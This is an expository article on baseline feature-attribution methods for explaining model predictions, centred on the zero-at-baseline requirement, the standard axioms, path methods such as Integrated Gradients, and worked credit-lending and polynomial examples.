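# Baseline attribution methods for explaining model predictions: the definition and the zero-at-baseline requirement

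## What a model attribution relative to a baseline is

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes features as input, such as the entries in a credit record or the pixels of an image, and returns a number. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its part in that number. Many methods compare the input with a second input, called the baseline, and divide the difference between the model's two outputs among the features. Developers use the scores to find faults in a model, a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and lenders use them to tell people why an application failed.

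### Why the comparison matters

Lending shows how much an attribution depends on the baseline. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official commentary allows more than one way to pick those reasons from a credit score. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the passing score. It may instead compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

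*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) includes a case in which the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for declining an applicant. The researchers simulated credit records and trained a model to estimate each applicant's log odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a higher number is worse. One applicant whom the model declined had an account at least 90 days past due and had drawn 53 percent of a revolving credit limit of $30,809. The researchers compared this applicant with two groups of 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. They chose the first group at random and the second for being sorted most similarly to the applicant by the model's decision trees. The scores, in log odds, were as follows.

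| Part of the credit record | Against random narrow passers | Against the most similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant's record and the model are the same in both columns. (The entries in the second column sum to 1.76 because of rounding.) People in the first group also used 53 percent of their credit limits on average, so heavy borrowing did not set the applicant apart from them, but late payment did, because only 54 percent of them had any account 30 or more days past due. Everyone in the second group had such an account, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average, so revolving credit became the leading reason.

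Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the shift was unusually large, but smaller shifts were common. Switching from one comparison group to the other changed the leading reason for 32 percent of declined applicants. Because the data were simulated, they could also replace the fitted model with the true formula for default risk while keeping the same comparison groups, which changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent. The choice of comparison group mattered more here than the model's errors. The commentary's first option does not settle which group to use, since both consist of people who narrowly passed.

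*Do not explain without context* (2021) makes the same point about credit models with broader groups. It explains one borrower's prediction against all applicants, then against defaulters only, then against people who repaid, and treats the three sets of scores as answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, summarize the role of the baseline as "Compared to what?" In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) connect this idea with psychological research on contrastive explanation, the idea that a request to explain an event is usually a request to explain why it happened instead of some alternative.

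### The model, the explicand, the baseline and the attribution

The model is a function F that takes n numbers, one per feature, and returns one number. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) defines F on a box, written [a, b], where the first feature can take any value from a1 to b1, the second any value from a2 to b2, and so on. For a grey-scale image, each pixel ranges from black to white.

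Many models return more than one number. An image classifier, for instance, returns a score for each class it can recognise. F is then one of those scores, such as the score for "cat", and the score for "dog" has its own attribution.

The user also chooses the scale of the output. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from Wells Fargo, prefer to explain declined loans in log odds because the fitted model is likely to be simpler on that scale than in probabilities. If the probability of default rises from 10 to 20 percent, the scores must add up to 0.10 on the probability scale or about 0.81 on the log-odds scale.

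The explicand, x, is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses this term. The baseline, x', is the reference input. Both are points in the same box, so a baseline is always a possible input to the model. An attribution is a vector A(x, x', F) with one score for each feature, and a baseline attribution method is a rule that computes this vector from an explicand, a baseline and a model output F.

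Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue for using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. Blaming something for an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. A neural network usually cannot leave a feature out, because it needs a value in every position, so the baseline supplies values that stand for absence. For an object recognition network they suggest a black image, though finding a suitable baseline is harder for other kinds of data.

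A method does not have to give an answer for every explicand, baseline and model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow for this in their definition, and they give an example with Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced. Integrated Gradients accumulates the model's partial derivatives along the straight line from baseline to explicand. (A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed.) For F(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), the two features are equal at every point on the line. Raising either feature raises the output, but lowering it leaves the output unchanged, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on the line and the integral is undefined. A small change to the explicand avoids this. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9), the first feature is larger everywhere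 after the start, so the partial derivatives are 1 and 0.

### What a score means

The definition by itself says very little about the scores. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out, it covers many methods that do not track the importance of features at all. A score gets a definite meaning from further conditions, and the most important of these for reading an attribution is completeness:

A1 + A2 + … + An = F(x) − F(x')

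Under completeness, each score is in the same units as F's output. A score of +3 means the feature accounts for 3 units of increase from the baseline's output to the explicand's, and a score of −3 means it accounts for 3 units of decrease. Whether an increase is good or bad depends on what F measures, and in the credit example a positive score counts against the applicant.

A single score can be larger than the whole difference when other scores are negative. Delinquency scored 1.87 in a gap of 1.76 because other parts of the record counted in the applicant's favour, and these have negative scores in the same column. Converting scores into percentages of the total can therefore be misleading.

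Dividing the change in output among the features is easy when the model is linear. If F(x) = b0 + b1x1 + … + bnxn, then Nair and colleagues give feature k the score bk(xk − x'k), its coefficient times its change from the baseline. The constant b0 cancels in F(x) − F(x'). The division is harder when features interact. The change in a term such as x1x2 is due to both features together, and completeness requires a method to divide that change but does not determine how.

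### Five axioms

Researchers in this field often state the properties they want from a method as axioms and then ask which methods satisfy them. Five of these come up again and again:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x'). If a model quotes one customer an insurance premium $300 above the baseline customer's, the scores sum to $300.
- Linearity: the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. A feature that scores 4 under one model and 10 under another scores 7 under the average of the two.
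- Dummy: a feature on which the model does not depend scores zero. If a hiring model recommends every man and no woman, an applicant's ability to lift heavy loads scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function receive the same attributions. It makes no difference whether a program calculates (x1 + x2)² or x1² + 2x1x2 + x2².
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal scores. For F = x1x2 with explicand (2, 2) and baseline (0, 0), both features score the same.

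The names of these axioms vary. Sundararajan and Najmi call completeness "efficiency", after the corresponding property in game theory, and Sundararajan and colleagues call dummy "Sensitivity(b)". *Explaining Risks* (2025), which applies attribution to financial models, lists completeness, linearity and dummy as the fundamental axioms.

The reasons for them also differ in kind. Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of the problem statement, since the aim is to apportion the entire difference. They argue for linearity on the grounds that an attribution forces a linear description onto a model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. The 2017 paper's argument for implementation invariance is practical. A network can have more parameters than it needs, so two training runs may arrive at different parameters for the same function. It would be odd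 if the explanation of a prediction depended on which run a developer kept.

Completeness also gives a formal reason for having a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Suppose a constant model F returns 1 for every input, and the scores must add up to F(x) alone. The model depends on no feature, so dummy requires every score to be zero, yet the scores must sum to 1. With a baseline, the scores must sum to 1 − 1 = 0, which is consistent with dummy.

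### An example with three baselines

A small function makes these ideas easier to check by hand. Let F(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)³, on any box large enough to contain the points below, and let the explicand be (5, 1). The output there is 6³ = 216. Three baselines give three different amounts to explain:

| Baseline x' | F(x') | F(x) − F(x') | What the comparison asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 216 | How did the two features together raise the output from zero? |
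| (5, 0) | 125 | 91 | With the first feature at 5 in both inputs, what did the second add by going from 0 to 1? |
| (5, 1) | 216 | 0 | How does the explicand differ from itself? |

The output at the first baseline is zero, so a complete attribution divides the whole of the model's output. Expanding the cube shows how far the axioms go in fixing that division:

(x1 + x2)³ = x1³ + 3x1²x2 + 3x1x2² + x2³

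At the explicand, the four terms equal 125, 75, 15 and 1. Linearity lets a method attribute each term separately and add the results. The term x1³ does not depend on the second feature, so dummy and completeness together assign all 125 units to the first. Likewise, the 1 unit from x2³ goes to the second. The two middle terms total 90 units and involve both features. Symmetry does not determine how to divide these units, because it applies only when the two features have equal values, and here they are 5 and 1. (With explicand (3, 3), the total would also be 216, and symmetry and completeness would assign 108 to each feature.) Methods that satisfy all five axioms can therefore divide the 90 units differently.

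Relative to the baseline (5, 0), only the second feature has changed. Moving it from 0 to 1 changes the output by 91 units when the first feature is 5, but would change it by only 1 unit if the first feature were 0. Most people would assign all 91 units to the second feature and nothing to the first, which has the same value in both inputs. The dummy axiom does not require this, because it applies only to features that the model never uses, and this model uses the first feature.

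With the third baseline, there is no difference to explain, so completeness requires only that the two scores add up to zero. Scores of 40 and −40 satisfy this, as do scores of 0 and 0. A further condition, the zero-at-baseline requirement, rules out the first pair directly by requiring every score to be zero when the explicand and the baseline are the same.

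## Stating the definition with and without the zero-at-baseline requirement

The zero-at-baseline requirement is A(x', x', F) = 0 for every baseline x' and every model output F. One published definition of a baseline attribution method includes this requirement, so a rule that violates it is not a baseline attribution method under that definition. Several other definitions omit the requirement and allow such a rule, though it may be a poor one.

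### The published definitions

Sundararajan and colleagues gave an early version of the definition in the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. For a function F with n inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, they define an attribution at input x relative to a baseline x' as a vector of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x). They do not define "contribution", so the definition puts no condition on the numbers. They introduce completeness later in the paper, as a property of Integrated Gradients.

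*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines a baseline attribution method as any function that takes an explicand, a baseline and a model output and returns n numbers, then uses axioms to narrow the class.

In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, a paper on models whose output must rise or fall with certain features, Chen (2023) gives almost the same definition as the 2022 paper but adds the condition A(x', x', F) = 0. Chen's later work omits this condition. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, assume for simplicity that no feature of the explicand is below its baseline value, which still allows the explicand to equal the baseline. *Explaining Risks*, which Chen wrote alone, assumes a baseline of zero and an explicand strictly above it, so the two are never equal and the condition would never apply.

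Lundstrom and Razaviyayn keep the definition broad and note that it therefore includes rules that ignore the baseline. Their examples are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. They also note that the literature normally uses "baseline attribution method" more narrowly, for methods that measure a feature's contribution by comparison with the baseline.

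| Definition | Year | Inputs it covers | Includes the requirement | Plain gradient counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | 2017 | Any two inputs | No | Yes |
| Lundstrom and colleagues | 2022 | Any two points in a box | No | Yes |
| Chen | 2023 | Any two points in a box | Yes | No |
| Chen and Gao | 2024 | Explicand at or above the baseline | No | Yes |
| *Explaining Risks* | 2025 | Explicand above a baseline of zero | No | Yes |
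| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | 2025 | Any two points in a box, with exceptions where a method is undefined | No | Yes |

The 2022 definition is broad, but it excludes methods that depend on how a model is implemented, because its third ingredient is the function F, not the network that computes F. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through a network's layers, violates this requirement, known as implementation invariance. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes DeepLIFT even though it uses a baseline, and admits the gradient, which doesn't use one. Lundstrom and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could widen the definition to include the model's implementation, and elsewhere in the paper they list DeepLIFT among the baseline attributions, in the ordinary sense of the term.

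Some definitions leave out the baseline. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, a feature attribution method is any mapping from an input and a model to a vector of scores, and the baseline appears only with the completeness property. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) gives a similar definition and uses baselines only when evaluating methods, to fill in the features that a test removes. Under such a definition, one has to fix a baseline for the method before stating the zero-at-baseline requirement.

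### Whether to build the requirement in

The argument for the requirement is that an attribution relative to a baseline explains why two inputs receive different outputs. When the inputs are the same, so are the outputs, and there is nothing to explain. If a lender compared an applicant with someone whose record was identical, a rule that returned +40 for late payments and −40 for income would be explaining a difference that does not exist. Including the requirement in the definition also excludes the plain gradient, which brings the term closer to its ordinary meaning.

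The main argument for a broad definition is that it lets uniqueness theorems rule out more alternative methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several such theorems for Integrated Gradients. One shows that, among path methods with monotone paths, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance (a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged). This leaves open whether another kind of method could also satisfy both. A second theorem covers every baseline attribution method that is defined wherever Integrated Gradients is. It shows that only Integrated Gradients satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity (if the output never falls on the way from baseline to explicand, no score is negative) and proportionality (if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero,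 the scores are proportional to the feature values). If the definition included the zero-at-baseline requirement, this second theorem would no longer cover methods that break the requirement.

A broad definition also makes it easier to criticise a method. Sundararajan and colleagues object to gradients because a feature can change the output and still have a gradient of zero. That objection presupposes that a gradient is an attribution.

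The choice of definition therefore matters most to someone who applies an existing theorem. A theorem about all baseline attribution methods, broadly defined, also holds for the subset that Chen's definition admits, but one that relies on Chen's extra condition may fail for the wider class.

The zero-at-baseline requirement is weak even where a definition includes it. For any given baseline, it fixes the scores only when the explicand is the baseline itself. A rule that assigns zero to every feature of every input meets the requirement. That rule also satisfies linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, which are four of the five common axioms. It violates the fifth, completeness, only when the model's outputs for the explicand and the baseline differ.

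There is also a mechanical way to make any rule comply, which is to subtract its scores at the baseline:

B(x, x', F) = A(x, x', F) − A(x', x', F)

The new rule B returns zero whenever the explicand equals the baseline, whatever A was, but that does not make B useful. If A is the gradient and the model is F = 3x1 + 2x2, the gradient is (3, 2) at every input, so B returns (0, 0) for every explicand, however much the output differs from its value at the baseline.

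### The feature-wise version

The stronger, feature-wise zero requirement is that Ai(x, x', F) = 0 whenever xi = x'i, whatever values the other features take. It implies the whole-vector requirement, because every score is zero when all the features equal their baseline values. The converse does not hold. Suppose again that F = (x1 + x2)³, with explicand (5, 1) and baseline (5, 0). The whole-vector requirement does not apply because the inputs differ, but the feature-wise requirement gives the first feature a score of zero. By completeness, the second feature then receives all 91 units.

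One of Chen's proofs needs the stronger version. It concerns models whose output never falls when a certain feature rises, such as a model that predicts default from the number of missed payments. Chen considers two axioms for such a feature:

- Demand individual monotonicity: raising the feature in the explicand never lowers its score. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, use an axiom of this kind for dividing costs.
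- Average individual monotonicity: the feature's score is not negative when the explicand is at or above the baseline.

Chen argues that any method with the demand property also has the average property. The score is zero when the explicand is at the baseline. Raising the feature from there cannot lower the score, so the score cannot become negative. This argument depends on the score being zero at the baseline, because even a rule that always gives every feature a negative score, such as −1, has the demand property.

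But this argument covers only explicands that differ from the baseline in that one feature. A rule for two features could score each one −1 if the other differs from its baseline value, and 0 otherwise. All scores are zero at the baseline, and raising a feature never changes its own score, so the rule has the demand property and meets Chen's definition. But when both features are above their baseline values, both scores are −1. The claim holds if the feature-wise version replaces the whole-vector one, because the argument can then start from an explicand in which only the feature of interest is at its baseline value. Chen's conclusion about Baseline Shapley still holds, because that method meets the feature-wise version.

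Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include the feature-wise version in an axiom called monotonicity and in two variants of it. Part i compares two models, F and G. If the output of G rises at least as steeply with a feature as the output of F does, everywhere between baseline and explicand, then the feature's score per unit of change, Ai / (xi − x'i), must be at least as high for G. This ratio is undefined when the feature has not changed, so part ii sets the score Ai to zero in that case.

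They justify this value as the continuous extension of part i. Suppose the partial derivative for some feature always lies between −2 and 3. Part i, together with completeness and dummy, then keeps the score per unit of change in the same range. If the feature is 0.01 above its baseline value, its score lies between −0.02 and 0.03, and the score approaches zero as the change does. The limit alone does not determine the score when the change is exactly zero, so the axiom has to state it.

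Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, give a different reason for the requirement. They study why the output for a single person or other unit changes between two moments, when both the inputs and the model may have changed. Their dummy axiom contains both versions of the requirement. The inputs as a whole score zero if none of them has changed, and any one input scores zero if it has not changed. They reason causally that something that stayed the same did not contribute to the change. For example, education affects wages, but if someone's education was the same at both moments, it does not explain why their wage went up.

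In their setting, the output can change even though the inputs do not. Suppose a lender updates its model, and a borrower's credit score rises from 600 to 640 with no change in the borrower's record. The whole 40-point difference is attributed to the new model. The causal argument still applies here, but the argument that there is nothing to explain does not, since the score has changed.

(Budhathoki and colleagues call their axiom "dummy" because they adapt it from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds players one at a time and averages each player's effect over all orders. It differs from the dummy axiom for a fixed model, which concerns features that the model never uses.)

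Under the feature-wise version, every black pixel in the explicand must score zero when the baseline is a black image. Lundstrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for Integrated Gradients, with the example of a model that identifies a blackbird, where the black pixels presumably matter. Any other method that meets the feature-wise requirement has the same problem, so one has to change the baseline or give up the requirement.

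### Missingness

The feature-wise requirement is easy to confuse with a property called missingness. The name comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on the Shapley value. They describe an input by a list of ones and zeros, where 1 marks a feature as present and 0 marks it as missing. A mapping turns this list back into a real input. What a zero stands for depends on the method:

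- For text, LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction) treats a zero as a word that does not occur.
- For images, LIME replaces a patch of the picture with an average of neighbouring pixels.
- DeepLIFT replaces the feature's original value with its reference value.

Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that the explicand's own list marks as missing. Under DeepLIFT's coding, with reference input (5, 0) and explicand (5, 1), the explicand's list is (1, 1) because both features have their original values. Missingness then applies to neither feature, although the first equals its reference value. The list (0, 1) produces the same input, since replacing 5 with 5 changes nothing, but under that list missingness would apply to the first feature. Unlike with the feature-wise requirement, then, the input values do not determine whether missingness applies.

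Lundberg and Lee need missingness because their explanations multiply each feature's score by 1 if the feature is present or 0 if it is missing, then add the results. Without missingness, a missing feature could have any score without changing the sum. All the methods they review already satisfy the property, and they use it to apply a uniqueness proof for the Shapley value to their explanations. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) still lists it as one of three properties that together determine a unique explanation.

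*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses "missingness" in a second sense, for the rule that employees receive nothing if they neither help nor hurt a company's profit, whichever colleagues they join. This is the dummy axiom from game theory. It leads to the feature-wise requirement if a player joins by switching one feature from its baseline value to its explicand value, as in Baseline Shapley. A feature with the same value in both inputs then changes nothing, so it scores zero. Someone who reads that a method "satisfies missingness" should check which meaning is intended.

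### The origin in cost sharing

Much of the theory of baseline attribution comes from the economic problem of dividing a joint cost among the people who cause it. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, set out a standard model. Each agent demands some quantity of a good, and a cost function C gives the total cost of meeting all the demands. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, and it never falls when demand rises. The agents' cost shares must be nonnegative and add up to the total cost.

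In this model the zero-at-baseline requirement holds automatically. The baseline is zero demand, where the total cost is zero, and non-negative numbers that add up to zero must all be zero. Moulin and Vohra note in passing that at zero demand the only method is trivial.

Sundararajan and colleagues brought cost-sharing results into machine learning on the grounds that cost sharing is attribution with the baseline fixed at zero. They cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the claim is false because, unlike the cost functions in Friedman's theorem, a model can have any output at the baseline, and its output can fall as a feature rises. Completeness therefore forces some scores to be negative. Once negative scores are allowed, path methods whose paths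 double back also satisfy the four axioms, although Friedman's theorem leaves them out. The simple argument for zero scores at the baseline also fails when scores can be negative, since 40 and −40 add up to zero.

Even in cost sharing, some methods don't satisfy the feature-wise version. Moulin and Vohra describe a method that divides every bill in fixed proportions, which the dummy axiom rules out. If two firms always split the cost of a water main equally and the total is $1,000, each pays $500, even if one of them uses no water. When neither firm uses any, both pay nothing, so the method still meets the whole-vector requirement.

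Dummy also rules out the proportional method, in which each agent pays in proportion to the quantity demanded, but for another reason. Under this method, an agent who demands nothing pays nothing, as the feature-wise version requires. However, the method violates dummy by charging agents whose demand costs nothing to serve. Moulin and Vohra do not treat dummy as the only fair principle. For example, postal services often charge the same for rural and urban mail although the costs differ, but charge more for international mail.

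Researchers moved from dividing a cost to dividing a change before the work on neural networks. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) start with a known function, initial values r and final values s. In their main example, a firm buys goods abroad, and its spending is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. They divide the change in spending between two quarters among quantity, price and exchange rate. Their definition includes completeness, and they point out that negative attributions can make sense although negative cost shares do not.

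Sun and Sundararajan also strengthen the dummy axiom so that a variable scores zero if the function does not depend on it between r and s. An unchanged variable has only one value in that range, so the function cannot depend on it there. For example, if the exchange rate is 1.5 in both quarters, it scores zero, even though spending depends on it in general. They use this step in one of their proofs, so the feature-wise requirement was in use twelve years before Chen added the whole-vector one to the definition. The 2017 paper, which Sundararajan also co-wrote, has only the ordinary dummy axiom.

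Sun and Sundararajan also consider a shortcut that divides F(s) and F(r) separately with a cost-sharing method, each relative to zero, and then subtracts. With F = (x1 + x2)³ and the proportional method, the result is as follows.

| | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at the explicand (5, 1) | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Shares at the baseline (5, 0) | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Difference | 55 | 36 | 91 |

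The differences sum to the right total and would all be zero if the two inputs were the same, so the shortcut satisfies completeness and the whole-vector requirement. But it gives 55 units to a feature that did not change. Sun and Sundararajan reject the shortcut because it describes a change from r down to zero and then up to s, and does not account for how the function behaves between r and s.

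## When the other axioms already imply the requirement

A definition needs to list the zero-at-baseline requirement separately only if its other axioms do not imply it. Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together do not imply it. Non-decreasing positivity combined with either completeness or linearity does imply it, and each published characterization of Integrated Gradients includes some assumption that has the same effect.

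### From feature-wise zeros to completeness

The feature-wise requirement implies the whole-vector one. If all the scores are zero, they also sum to zero, which is all that completeness requires when the input equals the baseline. In general, neither implication holds in reverse.

Completeness alone implies the requirement when a model has a single feature. For example, if a model predicts the price of a house from its floor area alone, there is only one score, and completeness makes it zero when the house and the baseline have the same area.

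Completeness, linearity and dummy also imply the requirement when the model has no interactions. Suppose F is a sum of separate functions, f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn), as in a linear regression. Sun and Sundararajan prove that only one attribution then satisfies these axioms. The term f1(x1) depends only on the first feature, so by dummy the other features get nothing for it, and by completeness the first feature gets f1(x1) − f1(x1'). By linearity, the attributions for the terms add up, so each feature i gets fi(xi) − fi(xi'), which is zero if the feature equals its baseline value. The requirement is therefore redundant for additive models, but not generally for models with interactions.

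### A closed path around the unit square

A path method computes the score of feature i by accumulating its share of the change in output along a curve γ from baseline to explicand:

Ai(x, x', F) = ∫ ∂F/∂xi(γ(t)) · γi'(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

When the explicand equals the baseline, the obvious curve between them is a single point, which gives zero scores. But the definition used by Lundstrom and colleagues allows any continuous, piecewise smooth curve, including one that leaves the baseline and returns to it.

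Let F = x1x2, with the explicand and baseline both at (0, 0) and a path that runs around the unit square. Only one feature changes along each side, so that feature receives the whole change in output along that side.

| Side of the square | Change in output | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
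| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The scores are −1 and +1, even though the explicand equals the baseline. Completeness holds because the scores add up to zero. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear, and dummy holds because an unused feature has a partial derivative of zero everywhere. Implementation invariance holds because the calculation uses only the function F. Using the straight line for every other pair of explicand and baseline gives a method for all inputs that agrees with Integrated Gradients except at this one point.

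The wrong scores can also be arbitrarily large. For example, a path that goes around the square ten times gives scores of −10 and +10.

Symmetry excludes this example. Swapping the features does not change x1x2, and both features are 0 in the explicand and the baseline, so their scores must be equal. But symmetry does not apply when the features have different values. If the explicand and the baseline are both (0, 1), the same loop, started from that corner, again gives −1 and +1. A method that uses the loop only in this case, and the straight line in all others, satisfies all five of the common axioms but violates the zero-at-baseline requirement.

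Affine scale invariance, under which a change of units leaves the scores unchanged, is more effective at forcing them to zero at the baseline. In the earlier example of the loop from (0, 0), measuring the first feature in units half as large doubles all its values. The input and baseline are both still (0, 0), but the model x1x2 becomes x1x2/2. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same, while linearity requires them to halve, so they must be zero.

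This argument works for any polynomial. We write the polynomial in terms of differences from the baseline and apply the argument to each term, using the dummy axiom for the constant term. The argument does not carry over directly to a model such as sin(x1)sin(x2), because changing the units does more than multiply that model by a constant.

### Non-decreasing positivity

A model is non-decreasing from x' to x if its output never falls along any monotone path from x' to x. In that case, non-decreasing positivity requires that no score be negative. For example, if a model's estimate of default risk never falls along any such path from the baseline values to an applicant's figures, no figure should be credited with lowering the risk.

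This restores the zero-at-baseline requirement. When x = x', each feature on a monotone path must start and end at the same value without turning back, so it stays constant. The output is therefore constant too, so every model counts as non-decreasing along the path, whatever it does elsewhere. Non-decreasing positivity then rules out negative scores, and completeness makes the scores add up to zero, so each score is zero.

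Linearity can replace completeness in the last step. At x = x', the model −F also counts as non-decreasing, so its scores are also at least zero. By linearity, the scores of −F are the negatives of the scores of F. Each score of F is therefore both at least zero and at most zero, so it must be zero.

Completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity do not imply the feature-wise version, which requires a zero score for any feature that equals its baseline value. A rule that splits F(x) − F(x') equally among all features satisfies all three axioms, so its scores are zero at the baseline. But for F = (x1 + x2)³, with baseline (5, 0) and explicand (5, 1), it gives 45.5 of the total 91 to the first feature, which has not changed.

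Equal splitting violates dummy, and once dummy is added, the axioms imply the zero-at-baseline requirement. In the same example, the output of F never falls on the way from (5, 0) to (5, 1), so the first feature's score is at least zero. The slope of F along this path, 3(5 + x2)², is at most 3 × 36 = 108, so the output of −F + 108x2 never falls either, and the first feature's score under that model is also at least zero. The term 108x2 does not involve the first feature, so by dummy it contributes nothing to that score. By linearity, the first feature's score under F is then at most zero. It must therefore be exactly zero, and completeness gives all 91 units to the second feature.

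The same steps work for any model with bounded partial derivatives, because adding a steep enough linear term in the features that changed stops the output from falling. Linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity together therefore imply the feature-wise requirement, even without completeness.

Sun and Sundararajan use a related axiom, conditional nonnegativity, that is stronger because it applies to one feature at a time. If the output never falls as feature i rises within the box between the two inputs, then the feature's score is at least zero when xi ≥ xi' and at most zero when xi ≤ xi'. When xi = xi', the box has no width in the direction of feature i, so every model counts as non-decreasing in that feature. Both bounds then apply, and the score must be zero. The axiom therefore implies the feature-wise version on its own, and a definition that includes it needs no separate zero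 requirement.

### Friedman's theorem and its repair

Friedman's 2004 theorem shows that the cost-sharing methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. Such an average assigns probabilities to the monotone paths from baseline to explicand, computes the scores along each path, and takes their expected value. The probabilities may depend on the baseline and explicand but not on the model. Baseline Shapley is one example, with one path for each order in which the features can switch.

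The theorem relies on conditions that neural networks may not meet. If it held for them, the four axioms would imply the requirement, because monotone paths cannot form loops.

| | Friedman's cost sharing | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always zero | Any input |
| Output at the baseline | Zero | Any number |
| Output as a feature rises | Never falls | Can rise or fall |
| Partial derivatives | Exist and are continuous everywhere | Can jump or be missing at kinks |
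| Scores | Never negative | Can be negative |

Sun and Sundararajan's 2011 treatment of the theorem was more careful than the one in the 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients. They wrote that they suspected something similar held for attribution, and none of their formal results rely on that suspicion.

The counterexample from Lundstrom and colleagues again uses F = x1x2, with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 0). Their path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0), which gives scores of 1 and −1. On the unit square, F never decreases when a feature increases, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths can produce a negative score. The second feature is 0 in both the baseline and the explicand but still scores −1, so the method also violates the feature-wise requirement.

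The same gap affects the Sensitivity(a) axiom. If the explicand and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must have a nonzero score. The 2017 paper derived this from completeness, but as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, the derivation works only if the unchanged features score zero. It fails, for example, if the model is changed to F = x1x2 − x1 and their path is kept. The output drops from 0 to −1 because the first feature went from 0 to 1, yet the first feature scores 0 and the second scores −1. Completeness and the feature-wise requirement together do imply Sensitivity(a).

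Lundstrom and colleagues correct the theorem by adding non-decreasing positivity. For models with continuous partial derivatives, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. They first shift and reflect the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and every feature rises. Then they add a linear term steep enough that the output never falls, as in the example with 108x2. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and by linearity they can subtract the scores of the added term.

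The result extends to networks with kinks, such as those built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, under two conditions. The method must be defined for the model and inputs in question, and almost none of the paths may spend any length of time on the kinks.

All of these averages meet the feature-wise requirement. A feature with the same value at the baseline and the input is constant along every monotone path, so γi' is zero throughout. The feature's score is therefore zero on each path, and its average score is zero too.

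The converse is false, because a method can meet even the feature-wise requirement and still violate non-decreasing positivity. Lundstrom and colleagues construct a method whose path goes around the unit square and then along the diagonal to (1, 1), and they stretch this shape to fit any other pair of inputs. If a feature equals its baseline value, the path does not move in that direction, so the feature scores zero. The method also satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. But for F = x1x2², with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), it gives x1 a score of −2/3 and x2 a score of 5/3, although the output never falls as either feature rises.

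### Are there methods without paths?

All the counterexamples so far are path methods whose paths double back. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance if and only if it is an average of path methods, monotone or not, whose paths have bounded length. The bound is necessary because an average over longer and longer loops may have no finite value.

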